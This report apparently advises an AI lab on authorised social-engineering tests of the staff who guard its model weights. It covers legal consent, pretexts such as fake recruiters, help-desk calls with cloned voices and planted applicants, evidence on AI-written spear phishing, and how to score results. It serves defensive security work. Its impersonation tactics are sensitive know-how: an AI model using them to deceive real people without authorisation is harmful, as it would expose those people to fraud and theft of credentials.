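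The two men spent most of a day in jail on burglary charges. Prosecutors reduced the charges to trespass and dropped them in January 2020. Six years later, the county agreed to pay the men $600,000 to settle their lawsuit.

The testers had written permission, but the client that gave it did not control the building. The contract documents were also inconsistent about when the testers could work and how they could get in, so state officials could disagree about what they had approved.

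A lab could easily make the same mistake, because it rarely owns everything that a test touches. The landlord may control the lobby, another company may employ the guards, and a contractor may run the help desk. Each should agree to the test in writing. NIST gives the same advice for testing networks that belong to someone else. The Bank of England's *CBEST Implementation Guide* warns that testers in Britain who lack permission for a system may break the Computer Misuse Act.

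NIST suggests that testers carry a one- or two-page memo stating what they may and may not do and whom to call, and that guards know how to verify a tester. A real intruder could carry a forged memo with an accomplice's phone number on it, so the guards should call a number they already have. Someone authorized to confirm the test has to answer that phone whenever testers are working. Before any attempt to enter a building, the lab should also tell a senior officer in the local police.

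### Legal review

The ECB lists several activities that need a lawyer's attention, including collecting staff passwords, sending people into a company under various guises, and deceiving staff by email, by phone or in person. The company's consent removes many of the legal problems, but not those that depend on the consent of the employee or a third party.

California requires everyone on a confidential call to agree before anyone records it, so a tester who phones a San Francisco help desk should take notes instead. The same law covers confidential conversations in person, so it is a bad idea for a tester posing as a visitor to wear a hidden microphone.

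Laws and platform rules limit whom testers can impersonate. California's anti-phishing law forbids anyone from seeking people's identifying information online by posing as a business without that business's approval. A lab can approve the use of its own name, but only its bank or software supplier can approve the use of theirs. Posing as a federal officer can be a crime, so testers can't pose as FBI agents. LinkedIn forbids fake profiles.

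Employment law protects some conversations, such as those about forming a union, so a tester must never pose as a union organiser or ask who supports a union. A lab should also bar testers from posing as journalists, regulators or safety researchers. This makes the test less realistic, since a spy might appeal to an employee's worries about AI, as RAND has pointed out. But after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, many employees would see a fake safety researcher as a trap for critics, and some would stop talking to real ones.

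In Germany, a works council, which represents a company's employees, has a say over technical systems that can monitor staff behaviour. These usually include software that logs who clicked on a test email. A lab with a German office can negotiate a standing agreement with the council that permits tests within a given year without revealing the dates.

### The few people who know

If the security team knows about a test, the lab learns nothing about how it would respond to a real attack. TIBER-EU therefore limits knowledge of the test to a "control team". The ECB's *TIBER-EU Control Team Guidance* (2025) recommends keeping this team as small as possible. It includes a lead with direct access to senior management, an executive who can settle disputes, and a few people who know the business well. Members may sign non-disclosure agreements, partly for their own protection, because it is awkward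 to work with colleagues while hiding a plan to trick them.

In the Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*, the people who know about the test sit at the top of the chain through which staff report incidents, so an alarm reaches one of them before it reaches the police.

The work may take more time than a busy executive expects. The ECB's estimates of weekly hours for a full TIBER-EU test add up to about 410 to 950 hours for the team lead and 250 to 530 for each other member. A test that targets only people should take much less time.

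A company can also cheat by warning its security team, leaving a weak system out of the test or pressing the testers for a more favorable report. In its rules, the Bank of England tells testers to report suspected cheating to the regulator. A lab has no such regulator, but it can let testers report suspected cheating directly to a committee of its board.

### Choosing whom to test

The lab should choose targets by job grade and test everyone in the grade or a random sample of it. It should not use a test to investigate someone it already suspects, because investigations need their own rules. It also should not pick people by nationality, for the same reasons that apply to vetting.

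The people around a custodian matter as much as the custodian. An attacker may find it easier to persuade a help-desk worker to reset a login than to persuade its owner to reveal it. An executive assistant may know who is travelling and when.

Testers should temporarily exclude some people, including anyone who is bereaved, seriously ill or in a dispute with the company. A human resources manager on the control team can remove names from the target list without telling anyone why.

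Targeting specific employees can embarrass them if the trick works. NIST advises companies to use the results to improve security and not to single anyone out, so the testers' report should describe which tactics succeeded and which failed, without naming employees.

### Five ways to approach staff

The ratings below are judgements, and costs will vary with the size of the company.

| Approach | What it can show | Realism | Cost | Possible harm |
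|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email | Whether staff comply with a false message or report it | High if personalised, low if everyone gets the same one | Days of work | Low, mainly embarrassment |
| Call to the help desk | Whether staff who reset logins check who is calling | High | Days of work | Low, though it falls on junior staff |
| False recruiter or collaborator | Whether researchers reveal secrets, and whether they report the contact | High | Weeks | Moderate, because it may reveal that someone wants to leave |
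| Visitor at the door | Whether guards and staff challenge a stranger | Moderate, since few attackers risk coming in person | Weeks, mostly for permissions | Serious if a guard or police officer uses force |
| Planted job applicant | Whether the company confirms that applicants are who they claim to be | High for labs that fear North Korean workers or state agents | Months | Moderate, because interviewers lose time and a real candidate may lose a place |

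Phishing emails are easy to send to all staff, but they mostly test a habit that staff have practised for years. If the company's filter blocks the message, the test doesn't show how staff would respond. The ECB does not want companies to switch off security controls to help the testers, so a lab that wants to know how staff treat messages its filter would have blocked should test that in a separate exercise.

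**Help-desk calls** probably give the most useful result for the money. The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025), which draws on 13 tests, lists as one weakness help desks that did little or nothing to authenticate callers. In a 2025 lawsuit, Clorox, the US maker of cleaning products, alleged that criminals got into its network in 2023 because its help-desk contractor, Cognizant, handed over passwords without checking the caller's identity. Clorox put its losses at $380 million. Cognizant denies responsibility and says Clorox hired it only for a narrow set of help-desk services. The remedy is a procedure that works even if the worker believes the caller, such as calling back on a number already on file.

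**A test with a fake recruiter or collaborator** is closest to the approaches that worry labs most. MITRE's experiment with LinkedIn messages shows how to run one. The tester can start with a question any employee could innocently answer, then ask for a little more each time to find the point at which people stop or report the contact. Because a tester who succeeds learns a real secret, the lab should use a vetted employee who already knows the subject and end the conversation at the first confidential answer. If someone turns out to be looking for another job, the tester should leave that out of the notes.

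A tester might pose as a delivery driver or technician and try to reach a meeting room. The tester could also leave a dummy recorder there, like the device found at OpenAI, to see whether staff notice it. The ECB allows attempts to get into buildings if the company formally consents and the testers stay within the law. At sites with armed guards, a walk-through that the guards know about would be safer than a surprise test.

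**A planted applicant** tests whether the lab would catch a false engineer like the one KnowBe4 hired. One person applies under a consenting colleague's real name and work history, and another person appears on the video calls. Nobody should forge a document, and the test has to end before the applicant fills in the government's right-to-work form, because a false answer there can be a crime. The test is also hard to keep secret from recruiters for the weeks that hiring takes. A lab that hires few people remotely may prefer to check a sample of recent hires against their passports.

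### AI-written messages and cloned voices

Language models have largely freed companies from having to choose between sending one crude test email to everyone and paying an expert to study each target. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues sent emails to 101 volunteers. About 12 per cent of recipients clicked the link in an ordinary junk message, compared with 54 per cent for messages written by human experts and 54 per cent for messages that an AI system researched and wrote alone. Human help raised the AI's figure only to 56 per cent. The volunteers had agreed to take part in a study, so they may have been less wary than employees at work, and clicking a link doesn't show that they would have given up a password.

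Fake voices and faces had also become convincing enough for large frauds. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent criminals about $25 million after a video call in which the other participants were fake versions of colleagues.

By 2025, AI was outperforming professionals in some comparisons. Hoxhunt, a company that sells phishing training, began comparing AI agents with its own expert testers in 2023. The AI was 31 per cent less effective than the humans at first and 24 per cent more effective by March 2025. Hoxhunt benefits when customers worry about AI, but its results point in the same direction as the academic result.

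In *People Are Poorly Equipped to Detect AI-Powered Voice Clones* (2025), Barrington, Cooper and Farid played short recordings to listeners. About 80 per cent of the time, listeners judged a real voice and its clone to belong to the same person. They recognised a cloned voice as artificial only about 60 per cent of the time, not far above guessing. The listeners did not know the speakers. A close colleague might do better, but a help-desk worker in a company of 3,000 has usually never met the caller.

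Developers have since replaced the models used in these experiments several times, so the results probably understate what an attacker can do at the end of 2026. The Bank of England already lists AI-driven automation among the techniques of the most capable attackers. A lab that tests its custodians with one generic email would be preparing them for an outdated threat. A familiar voice should also no longer count as proof of identity, which is another reason to test whether the help desk calls back.

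AI tools also bring risks. Testers should clone the voice only of someone who has agreed to it, and delete the samples and the clone afterwards. They should not paste employees' personal details into an outside company's service. If an AI agent talks with an employee, a person should approve each message, because the agent may improvise a threat or an offer that the rules forbid.

### What stays off limits

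Real spies befriend parents at playgrounds, seduce people, threaten their relatives and pay bribes. The ECB requires contracts with testers to prohibit blackmail, threats and bribery, and leaves other limits to be decided for each test. Its *TIBER-EU Red Team Test Plan Guidance* (2025) has testers write down the ethical boundaries for social engineering and how they will protect people's privacy.

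A lab should not use pretexts that involve family members, romance, health or money that staff badly need. Even email tests have caused distress. In December 2020 the web company GoDaddy sent staff a test email promising a $650 holiday bonus, during a pandemic in which many families were short of money. In August 2024 the University of California, Santa Cruz, sent one that falsely reported an Ebola case on campus. Both organisations apologised.

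These limits leave a serious gap, because an enemy might use a romance or a threat, and the lab cannot learn who would resist either without testing for it. The custodians may also be least prepared for the methods most likely to break them. But a realistic threat test would have to frighten someone, and a realistic romance would take months of false affection. The lab might learn only how one person behaved once, and lose that person's trust. The American Psychological Association's ethics code forbids researchers to deceive people about research likely to cause severe emotional distress, and an employer has less excuse than a researcher, because its staff cannot easily refuse to take part.

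The lab can learn most of what it needs in other ways. It mainly wants to know whether a custodian under pressure could do serious damage alone, and whether that person would ask for help.

A company can ask one custodian to act as if somebody had bribed them and see how far they get before a colleague or a control stops them. The Bank of England sees particular value in simulating malicious insiders with extensive access, because this tests the defences inside a network, which are often weaker than those at the edge.

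For the second, the company can hold a tabletop exercise, in which staff talk through an invented case. For example, a custodian's brother calls from abroad and says that officials have visited him. Staff discuss whom the custodian would phone and what would happen to the custodian's access that night. The exercise often shows that nobody knows the number, or that the official answer is to suspend the person, which would discourage anyone from calling. It is a weak guide to what people would do when frightened, because they tend to describe how they ought to behave.

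In the integrity tests that RAND recommends for custodians, a tester posing as a recruiter may mention paid consulting, as a real recruiter would. The tester should go no further, and should never hand over money or agree on a price.

Even a mild test deceives people, so the lab should tell all staff in general terms that it runs tests, what the tests will never involve and how it will use the results. It can put this in the agreement that staff sign each year. The notice may make people slightly more suspicious in the weeks after they read it, which is useful to the lab.

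### Captured material and stopping the test

To write convincing messages, testers have to research the custodians' names, habits and contacts, and the resulting file is just what a foreign intelligence service would want. NIST notes that companies may require background checks or even clearances for testers. Anyone testing custodians should go through the same vetting as the custodians. Testers should store the file encrypted and delete it on an agreed date.

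It is safest not to capture passwords at all. A fake login page can record that somebody typed something without keeping what they typed. If a password reaches the testers, the lab should change it at once in a people-only test, but may wait until the end of a longer one. After TIBER-EU tests, the ECB requires testers to delete or change any credentials they have compromised. No tester should ever handle real weights. Testers can show that they could have reached the weights by retrieving a decoy file of random numbers stored beside them.

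The written rules should say what ends an approach or the whole test:

- An employee seems frightened or distressed, or starts talking about family or health.
- An employee is about to call the police, a regulator or a journalist.
- The security team is about to shut down important systems.
- A tester reaches real weights, personnel files or another company's data.
- There are signs of a real attack.
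- An employee offers to sell secrets or admits to past wrongdoing.

In the fourth case, the tester backs out and tells the control team what they saw. In the last, the tester ends the conversation and leaves the decision to the company's lawyer. The company should decide beforehand what it would do next, because it may have found a real danger or pushed someone into saying something they would never otherwise have said.

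A test and a real attack look the same to the employee. Before a test starts, the ECB has testers give the control team the internet addresses and emails they plan to use, and a lab should add phone numbers. The control team can then check any report against the list. Staff should not try to work out whether an approach is a test, because an employee who assumes a strange recruiter is part of one and deletes the message may have ignored a spy.

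Under ECB guidance, the control team lets staff respond to an alarm inside the company and steps in only if the response would cause unwanted damage or involve outsiders. A custodian who thinks a foreign agent has contacted them might reasonably call the FBI, so a lab should warn its FBI contact before it sends out testers posing as recruiters.

### Telling people afterwards

The lab should quickly tell anyone who reports an approach that it was a test, and thank them. It should privately tell people who complied, through someone other than their manager, before any results circulate. That conversation should cover what the testers did, what the lab has recorded and who will see it. It is also the best time to ask them why they believed the story.

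The security team needs a different session. After TIBER-EU testing ends, the testers have four weeks to write their report, and the defenders then write their own, comparing what they noticed with what the testers did. The two sides replay the attack together and can also try variations on it, which the ECB's *TIBER-EU Purple Teaming Guidance* (2025) calls purple teaming, after the red team that attacks and the blue team that defends.

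### A plan for 60 weight custodians

The test at the invented lab of 3,000 people is meant to find out whether an outsider could take one useful step towards copying the weights by deceiving one of the 60 custodians or someone who supports them.

Five people know about the test: the chief operating officer, who can stop it at any time; a lead from internal audit; an employment lawyer; a human resources manager; and one custodian, who explains how the systems work. That leaves 59 custodians to test.

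| Weeks | What happens | What counts as the testers' success |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Agree the question and limits, complete the legal review, and get written consent from the landlord, guard company and help-desk contractor | None |
| 5–6 | Testers gather public information about the custodians' work, and the control team removes anything about families or health | None |
| 7–8 | Personalised emails to all 59 custodians, with varied content and timing | Someone enters details on a false login page that stores nothing |
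| 9–10 | Ten calls to the help desk about the informed custodian's account, some in that person's cloned voice | The help desk resets the login without the required checks |
| 11–12 | A false collaborator contacts 20 custodians | Someone gives one confidential answer |
| 13 | A visitor tries to reach an ordinary meeting room in working hours and leave a dummy recorder | The recorder stays there for two days |
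| 14 | The informed custodian asks colleagues to approve copying a decoy file without the proper request | A colleague approves it |
| 15–16 | Private conversations, a joint session with the security team, deletion of the testers' files | None |

Active testing lasts eight weeks, fewer than the 12 that TIBER-EU requires, because the testers do not have to break through a network. The whole plan takes about four months, compared with nine to 12 months for a CBEST assessment.

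The emails come first because they are common enough that one more should not put everyone on guard. The visitor and the request to copy a decoy come last because people will talk about them. Anyone who reports an approach learns the same day that it was a test and promises to keep quiet. Everyone else finds out in week 15, which could be eight weeks after they received an email, but an employee who never noticed anything wrong has nothing to worry about in the meantime.

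The Week 14 test is the closest the plan comes to testing what a bribed or blackmailed custodian could do. It depends on dual authorisation. If the second person approves whatever a trusted colleague sends, the lab is in effect relying on one person. The informed custodian should know the colleagues well enough for the request to seem normal, and should not plead or claim an emergency.

If the lab can run only one stage, it should make the help-desk calls. They cost little, upset few people, and reveal faulty procedures that the lab can change that week. If it can run two, it should add the week 14 request, which needs no outside testers and directly tests the control that matters most when deception succeeds.

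## Scoring a social-engineering test

The planned test of 60 weight custodians would give the lab a record of who did what and when. The lab should decide before the test which numbers to take from that record, because a manager who chooses afterward can usually find one that makes the test look like a success.

### Four measures

**The failure rate** is the share of tested people who did what the simulated attacker wanted. Many companies count clicks on a link, but a click is often only the first step. *A Phish Scale* (Steves, Greene and Theofanos, 2019) describes an exercise in which NIST sent about 5,000 of its own staff a false warning about their security tokens. Of these, 8.7 per cent clicked and 2.1 per cent entered login details. A lab should define failure as the act that would have helped a real attacker, such as entering a password, resetting a custodian's login or giving a confidential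 answer.

Scoring a test also requires choosing the denominator for the failure rate. Dawkins and Jacobs (2023), in *NIST Phish Scale User Guide*, divide by everyone who was sent the message. *Revisiting Email Spoofing Attacks* (2018) argues for counting only those who opened it, since the others had no chance to be fooled. Counting everyone shows how exposed the company is, while counting only those who opened the message shows how well people judge what they read. Counting everyone is usually more practical because email settings can stop the sender from seeing who opened a message.

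**The reporting rate** is the share of tested people who told the security team. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analysed 192,840 test emails that a US university sent to its staff between 2016 and 2020. Recipients clicked on 12.5 per cent and reported 5.6 per cent. Some people both clicked and reported, and they are worth counting separately because an engineer who enters a password and reports it ten minutes later gives the company a chance to lock the account.

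Comparing **time to first report** with **time to first failure** shows whether the security team would have had a warning before the attacker had a way in. Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, sent one test email each to 12,511 employees of a US financial technology firm. Of the 19 different emails they used, 17 drew both clicks and reports. For nine of those 17, the first report came before the first click, typically by about half an hour. The researchers concluded that a company would need automated responses to use so short a warning.

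This measure suits emails sent to many people at once. When a spy approaches a single custodian, nobody else can raise the alarm, so a lab should also time how long the security team takes to cut off access once someone has been fooled.

**How far the attacker could have gone** depends on the controls that remain after a staff member is fooled. Testers should record the furthest point they reached, from a captured login to a copied decoy file, and what stopped them. One help-desk worker who resets a custodian's login may do more damage than 20 office staff who type their passwords into a fake page.

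In *Phishing in Organizations*, Lain, Kostiainen and Capkun (2021) could not tell whether employees had typed valid passwords, because data-protection concerns ruled out recording it. A false login page that stores nothing has the same limitation. The lab can get around it by giving the testers an account with the same permissions as the person they fooled.

### Why a click rate alone misleads

Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, studied ten test emails sent over eight months to 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a hospital group. A false notice about an Outlook password fooled 1.8 per cent of recipients, while one about vacation policy fooled 30.8 per cent. A manager who sent the vacation notice first and the password notice later could therefore report a 94 per cent drop in the failure rate even if staff had learned nothing.

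A low click rate may mean that staff are careful, but Steves and colleagues point out that it may also mean the message was too easy to spot, had little to do with most people's work or resembled an earlier test. Some companies set a target of about 2 per cent. Rozema and Davis think companies could meet that target just by sending messages that are easy to spot.

Industry averages are no better for judging a score. Help Net Security's *Keepnet contributes voice and SMS phishing data to the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (2026) gives the median click rates in Verizon's annual study of security breaches as 1.4 per cent for email tests and 2 per cent for tests by phone call or text message. The click rate at the university in Hydari's study was nearly nine times the email median, but we can't tell whose staff were more careful without knowing how hard the messages were to recognise as fake. The phone figure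 is also uncertain, since Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) had only 35 campaigns that did not use email.

### NIST's Phish Scale

The Phish Scale rates how hard an email is to recognise as false, so that a company can judge its click rate against the difficulty of the message. Someone who knows the recipients' work applies it in three steps:

1. **Count the cues.** NIST lists 23 kinds of feature that might give an email away or tempt someone to click, including spelling mistakes, hidden link addresses, deadlines and threats. The rater counts every instance. One to eight cues is "few", nine to 14 is "some" and 15 or more is "many".
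2. **Score the premise**, meaning how well the story fits the recipients. The rater gives 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8 points for each of five elements: whether the email imitates a workplace process, whether it is relevant to the recipients' work, whether it fits current events, whether ignoring it seems risky, and whether staff have had training or warnings about this kind of message. The rater adds the first four and subtracts the fifth. A total of 10 or less is "weak", 11 to 17 is "medium" and 18 or more is "strong".
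3. **Look up the rating** in this table:

| | Weak premise | Medium premise | Strong premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few cues | Moderately difficult | Very difficult | Very difficult |
| Some cues | Moderately to least difficult | Moderately difficult | Very difficult |
| Many cues | Least difficult | Moderately difficult | Moderately difficult |

Suppose testers email the custodians, pretending to be the team that runs the computing cluster, and ask them to confirm their access to the weights before Friday's maintenance. The email has five cues: a look-alike address, a hidden link, a deadline, an imitation of an internal process and a sender posing as a colleague. The premise might score 8 for process, 8 for relevance, 4 for timing and 6 for consequences, minus 6 for training, for a total of 20. The email has few cues and a strong premise, so it is very difficult to detect.

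Under the counting rule, deadlines, threats and impersonating a boss are all cues, and a message with more cues is rated easier. A tester who adds pressure to a message can therefore make it more persuasive while lowering its difficulty rating. A high premise score only partly corrects this.

### How well the scale predicts behaviour

Steves and colleagues first applied the scale to seven exercises at NIST. The three emails they rated very difficult had click rates of 20.5, 43.8 and 49.3 per cent, and the other four had rates between 8.7 and 11.6 per cent. This was a weak test because the researchers had used the same click rates to help set the boundary between "few" and "some" cues, and because five of the exercises involved only about 70 people each. All the data came from NIST, according to Help Net Security's *Phish Scale*, so it was unclear whether the scale would work elsewhere.

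The study by Rozema and Davis was the first large trial outside NIST. Click rates rose with difficulty, as predicted, from 7.0 per cent for easy emails to 8.7 per cent for medium ones and 15.0 per cent for hard ones. But difficulty explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in who clicked, partly because so few people clicked on anything.

The firm's ratings also differ from NIST's table. Its raters classed a notice about an undelivered email as easy, but it had 13 cues and a premise that fitted the workplace well, which NIST rates very difficult. They classed a vague warning about software vulnerabilities as hard, but it had 18 cues and a premise that fitted poorly, which NIST puts in the easiest group. The study is therefore better evidence for the judgment of experienced security staff than for NIST's formula as a way to rank messages by difficulty.

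Raters may also disagree about the premise. *How to Scale a Phish* (Dawkins and Jacobs, 2023) reports that, of five organisations asked to try the scale, four found it useful but two found parts of the premise score difficult to apply. Attackers also increasingly use AI to write phishing emails, which may contain few of the mistakes that the scale counts. The scale does not cover phone calls or visitors.

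A lab can compare two rounds without relying on the ratings. It writes two messages, sends each to a random half of the staff, and swaps them in the next round. Each message is then tested in both rounds on people who had not seen it before.

### The chance that somebody fails

An attacker who wants a way in needs only one person to fail. If each person fails with probability p, each resists with probability 1 − p, and all n people resist with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one fails is therefore:

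1 − (1 − p)^n

| Failure rate | 20 people | 60 people | 300 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18% | 45% | 95% |
| 2% | 33% | 70% | 99.8% |
| 5% | 64% | 95% | Over 99.9% |

Halving the failure rate from 2 to 1 per cent makes little difference in a group of 300, because somebody will still almost certainly fail. Cutting the group to 20 reduces the chance that anyone fails from near certainty to one in three, even at the 2 per cent rate. This supports reducing the number of people who can reach the weights before spending much on making each of them harder to fool.

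Dual authorisation helps less than it might seem to. If any two custodians can copy the weights, an attacker who tries all 60, each with a 2 per cent chance of being fooled, has a 34 per cent chance of fooling at least two. The rule is much stronger if the system pairs people at random for each operation, or if the second person has to confirm the request by speaking to the first.

The formula assumes that failures are independent, meaning that one person's failure does not change another's chance of failing. Ordinary differences between people have little effect on the result. If two people in a group of 20 each have an 11 per cent chance of failing and the other 18 each have a 1 per cent chance, the average is still 2 per cent, and the chance of at least one failure is 34 per cent instead of 33.

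Factors that affect everyone at once matter far more. Suppose the company's filter blocks an attacker's email half the time, and 4 per cent of recipients fail when it gets through. The average failure rate is again 2 per cent, but the chance of fooling at least one of 300 people falls from 99.8 to 50 per cent, because half the time nobody sees the message. A warning from an alert colleague has a similar effect.

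Repeated attempts on the same people are not independent either. In the university's records, people who had clicked on one test email clicked on the next 20 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for people who had not. Hydari and colleagues attribute most of the gap to lasting differences between people. Ten emails to 20 people are therefore not equivalent to one email to 200. Repeated attempts still fool more people than a single one. At UC San Diego Health, 56 per cent of employees failed at least once in eight months, although the average email fooled only about one in eight.

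### What a small test can prove

Suppose all 60 custodians receive a false email and none of them fails. If each had a 5 per cent chance of failing, the chance of no failures would be 0.95^60, or 4.6 per cent. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, the lab can rule out only failure rates above 4.9 per cent. Dividing three by the number of people tested gives roughly the same limit.

Testing every custodian does not remove this uncertainty. The lab wants to know how they will respond to the next attack, but it has only seen how they responded to one message on one day. Even if none of the 60 fell for the test, the true failure rate could be 4.9 per cent, and an equally good email would then fool at least one of them about 95 per cent of the time.

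The smaller stages of the plan provide even weaker evidence. If none of the 20 custodians approached by the false collaborator gives a confidential answer, the true rate could still be 14 per cent. If the help desk handles all ten calls correctly, it could still be mishandling a quarter of calls, and perhaps more if the same careful worker answered several of them. To show that a failure rate is below 1 per cent, a lab would need to test 299 people and find no failures.

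A single failure can be much more informative than a pass, because one wrongful reset in ten calls is enough to show that the procedure is faulty, whatever the exact failure rate.

### Comparing two rounds

Suppose 10 per cent of staff fail in the first round and the lab hopes to cut this to 5 per cent. The number of people it needs in each round depends on how often it is willing to be wrong. By convention, a test should have no more than a 5 per cent chance of reporting a change when there is none, and at least an 80 per cent chance of noticing a real one. These choices give the multipliers 1.96 and 0.842 in the standard formula, where 0.075 is the average of the two rates:

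n = (1.96 × √(2 × 0.075 × 0.925) + 0.842 × √(0.10 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.95))² ÷ 0.05² ≈ 435

The lab therefore needs about 435 people in each round, or 582 if it wants a 90 per cent chance of noticing the improvement. The formula assumes that each round tests different people. Testing the same people twice can reduce the number needed somewhat, but they may remember the first test.

With 60 people a round, the lab would expect six failures and then three, a difference that could easily be luck. Even a fall from six to one would not be statistically significant by the conventional test, though a fall from six to none would. A lab should not credit or blame its security team for small changes in the number of custodians who fail.

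Larger samples can mislead too. *Does Phishing Training Work?* (Rozema and Davis, 2025), an early poster based on about 4,000 people, reported that interactive training raised reporting by 37 per cent. The effect was no longer statistically significant in the full study of 12,511 people.

### One test of 100 staff, scored six ways

Suppose a lab sends 100 engineers and administrators a phishing email that it has rated very difficult to spot. Twelve click the link, and four of them enter their login details. Thirty report the email, including three who had clicked. The first person enters a password after six minutes, and the first report arrives after nine. One of the four who entered a password is an administrator. Using an account with the same permissions, the testers reach the system that holds a decoy file, but the second approver refuses to release the file.

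| Criterion | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| No more than 5% click | 12% | Fail |
| No more than 5% enter login details | 4% | Pass |
| At least 25% report | 30% | Pass |
| First report comes before first failure | Nine minutes against six | Fail |
| No stolen login leads to a sensitive system | One did | Fail |
| Nobody can copy the decoy file with one stolen login | Second approver refused | Pass |

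A manager who wants good news could report only the second and third lines, and a critic could report only the first and fourth. The pass on login details is also uncertain, because four failures among 100 people are compatible with a true failure rate of 1 to 10 per cent.

The last two lines matter most for a lab worried about its weights. They show that an attacker who deceived one administrator could get within one approval of the file, and that the approval step worked this time. The lab would have a clear reason to change the administrator's access even if every other line had been a pass.

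Requiring zero failures would be a mistake for a group this size. Even if each person had only a 1 per cent chance of failing, a group of 100 would miss that standard 63 per cent of the time. The result would depend largely on chance, and whoever runs the tests would soon start sending easier emails to meet the standard.

### What spoils a score

**Warnings between colleagues** lower the failure rate without making anyone better at spotting a deception. In *A Study of Different Awareness Campaigns in a Company* (2023), nine people asked the support team whether a test email was real, and the team told them about the exercise and asked them to keep it secret. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) describes a year-long test that sent emails at varying times, partly to stop staff from alerting each other.

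If a lab staggers the emails, it can no longer tell whether one person's report would have protected the others in a real attack, when the lab would want someone to post a quick warning in the team's chat. A lab could send one round all at once to measure the group's response and stagger another to measure individuals. Afterwards it should ask people whether anybody had warned them.

**Security scanners** open links to check them, and the testers' software may record this as a person clicking. During the UC San Diego Health study, a wrong setting let Microsoft's scanner open links in two of the early months, so the researchers removed every click that came from a Microsoft address. In months three and four, another wrong setting led the filter to quarantine nearly all the emails to one group each month, which would have made those people look perfectly careful. The researchers dropped each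 affected group's results for that month.

An email scanner can ruin the timing measure by opening the link within seconds of delivery. Counting only people who enter details avoids most of the problem. The lab can also send the email to a few mailboxes that nobody reads, where any click must come from software.

Counts of reports can also be wrong, because some people will phone the help desk or tell their manager instead of pressing the button for suspicious emails. The lab should count them as having reported.

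Easy test messages inflate scores, especially when the person who chooses the message is also judged by the result. Someone outside the security team should approve the message and its difficulty rating before the test, and the lab should include that rating whenever it reports the score.

Punishment gives people a reason to hide mistakes. An engineer who expects a failed test to count against a promotion may close the false page and say nothing, and may do the same after a real attack. Others may protect themselves by reporting every unfamiliar email, which raises the reporting rate but gives the security team many false alarms. A lab can check for over-reporting by tracking how many legitimate messages staff report. UC San Diego Health told its employees that their results would not affect their jobs.

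## What to change after a test

A lab whose staff do badly in a test will probably order more training, because it is cheap and many regulators require it. Experts still disagree about whether it works, and *Beyond the Click* (Dawkins and Haney, 2026), a discussion with three specialists, describes the subject as hotly debated. Large experiments inside companies provide clearer evidence that the usual training changes behaviour very little.

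### Experiments on anti-phishing training

Companies mostly train staff through a yearly course for everyone and a web page that explains the mistake to anyone who falls for a test email. Researchers call the second method embedded training.

*Phishing in Organizations* describes a 15-month experiment at a company with more than 56,000 employees. The 14,773 participants received eight test emails, and a random half saw a training page when they fell for one. The trained half did worse, entering login details or switching on the harmful part of an attachment 2,730 times, against 2,155 for the untrained half. Questionnaire answers suggest a reason. Of those who remembered the page, 43 per cent said seeing it made them feel safe, and 40 per cent said the company was protecting them from bad emails. Some may have thought the page had blocked a real attack.

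At UC San Diego Health, Ho and colleagues compared four kinds of training page with a control group that saw only an error message. Trained staff failed 1.7 percentage points less often on average. Failure rates varied much more from one email to another, and trained and untrained staff fell for the false vacation notice about equally often. The researchers also found no significant link between how recently people had taken the yearly course and whether they failed.

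Rozema and Davis trained employees before testing them. About 6,000 watched lectures, another 6,000 also practised on sample emails, and 462 had no training until the study was over. In the test, 10.5 per cent of trained staff clicked and 9.7 per cent reported the email, compared with 9.8 and 8.9 per cent of untrained staff. Neither difference was statistically significant. But because the untrained group was small, training could, by a rough calculation, have lowered the click rate by two percentage points or raised it by more than three. The study therefore cannot rule out a benefit as small as the one at UC San Diego Health.

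None of the three experiments showed a large benefit, and the wider literature suggests that training mostly changes what people know. Prümmer, van Steen and van den Berg (2024) pooled 69 studies of security training and found a large average effect on knowledge and attitudes, at 1.02 standard deviations. The effect on behaviour was 0.36 standard deviations, with a margin of error that included zero.

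### Why the training page does so little

Most staff never see a lesson that appears only after they click a link in a test email. In a typical phishing test at UC San Diego Health, about nine in ten employees did not click. More than half of the visits to a lesson lasted under ten seconds, and staff finished only 24 per cent of the lessons. People who had finished an interactive lesson had 19 per cent lower odds of failing a later test, but they may have been more careful to begin with. With non-interactive lessons, each extra lesson a person finished was associated with 18.5 per cent higher odds of failing.

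In *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of training separately from the effect of the reminder that comes with it. They sent three test emails to 4,554 employees of a Swiss company. After a failure, some people saw a training page. Others got an email the next morning, copied to their manager, warning that a second failure would mean compulsory training. Some got both, and a control group got neither. The table covers people who failed at least one test.

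| What people received after a failure | Failed two tests | Failed all three |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.6% | 7.9% |
| Training page | 21.2% | 0.7% |
| Warning email | 14.0% | 1.5% |
| Both | 13.3% | 0.7% |

The warning email did not teach anyone how to spot phishing, yet it worked about as well as the page. The researchers concluded that people fall for phishing because they are not paying attention, not because they lack knowledge, and that they benefit from a reminder of the threat. Offering a box of chocolates for correct reports had no visible effect. The groups were small and the experiment lasted weeks, so it gives little evidence of how long a reminder works. In a 2020 study described by Cybersecurity Dive, people were still better at spotting false emails four months after training, but not after six.

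The wording of the page may matter too. In the university records that Hydari and colleagues analysed, pages that urged people to report suspicious emails largely removed the tendency of past clickers to click again, while pages that marked up the clues in the email slightly increased it. The records come from ordinary operations, not a randomised trial.

### The case for training

In *Does cybersecurity awareness training deliver any value?*, Grimes responds to the UC San Diego Health study on behalf of KnowBe4, which sells such training. He argues that researchers test weak programmes. He says that when KnowBe4's customers train and test staff at least monthly, the share of staff who click falls from more than 30 per cent to under 5 per cent. He admits he is biased. His figures also lack an untrained group for comparison, so easier emails or staff turnover could explain some of the drop.

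UC San Diego Health sent test emails about once a month, and its yearly course came from KnowBe4. But it gave monthly lessons only to people who had just failed, so it did not test the programme that Grimes recommends. He also fairly points out that technical defences let through many attacks that staff then have to deal with.

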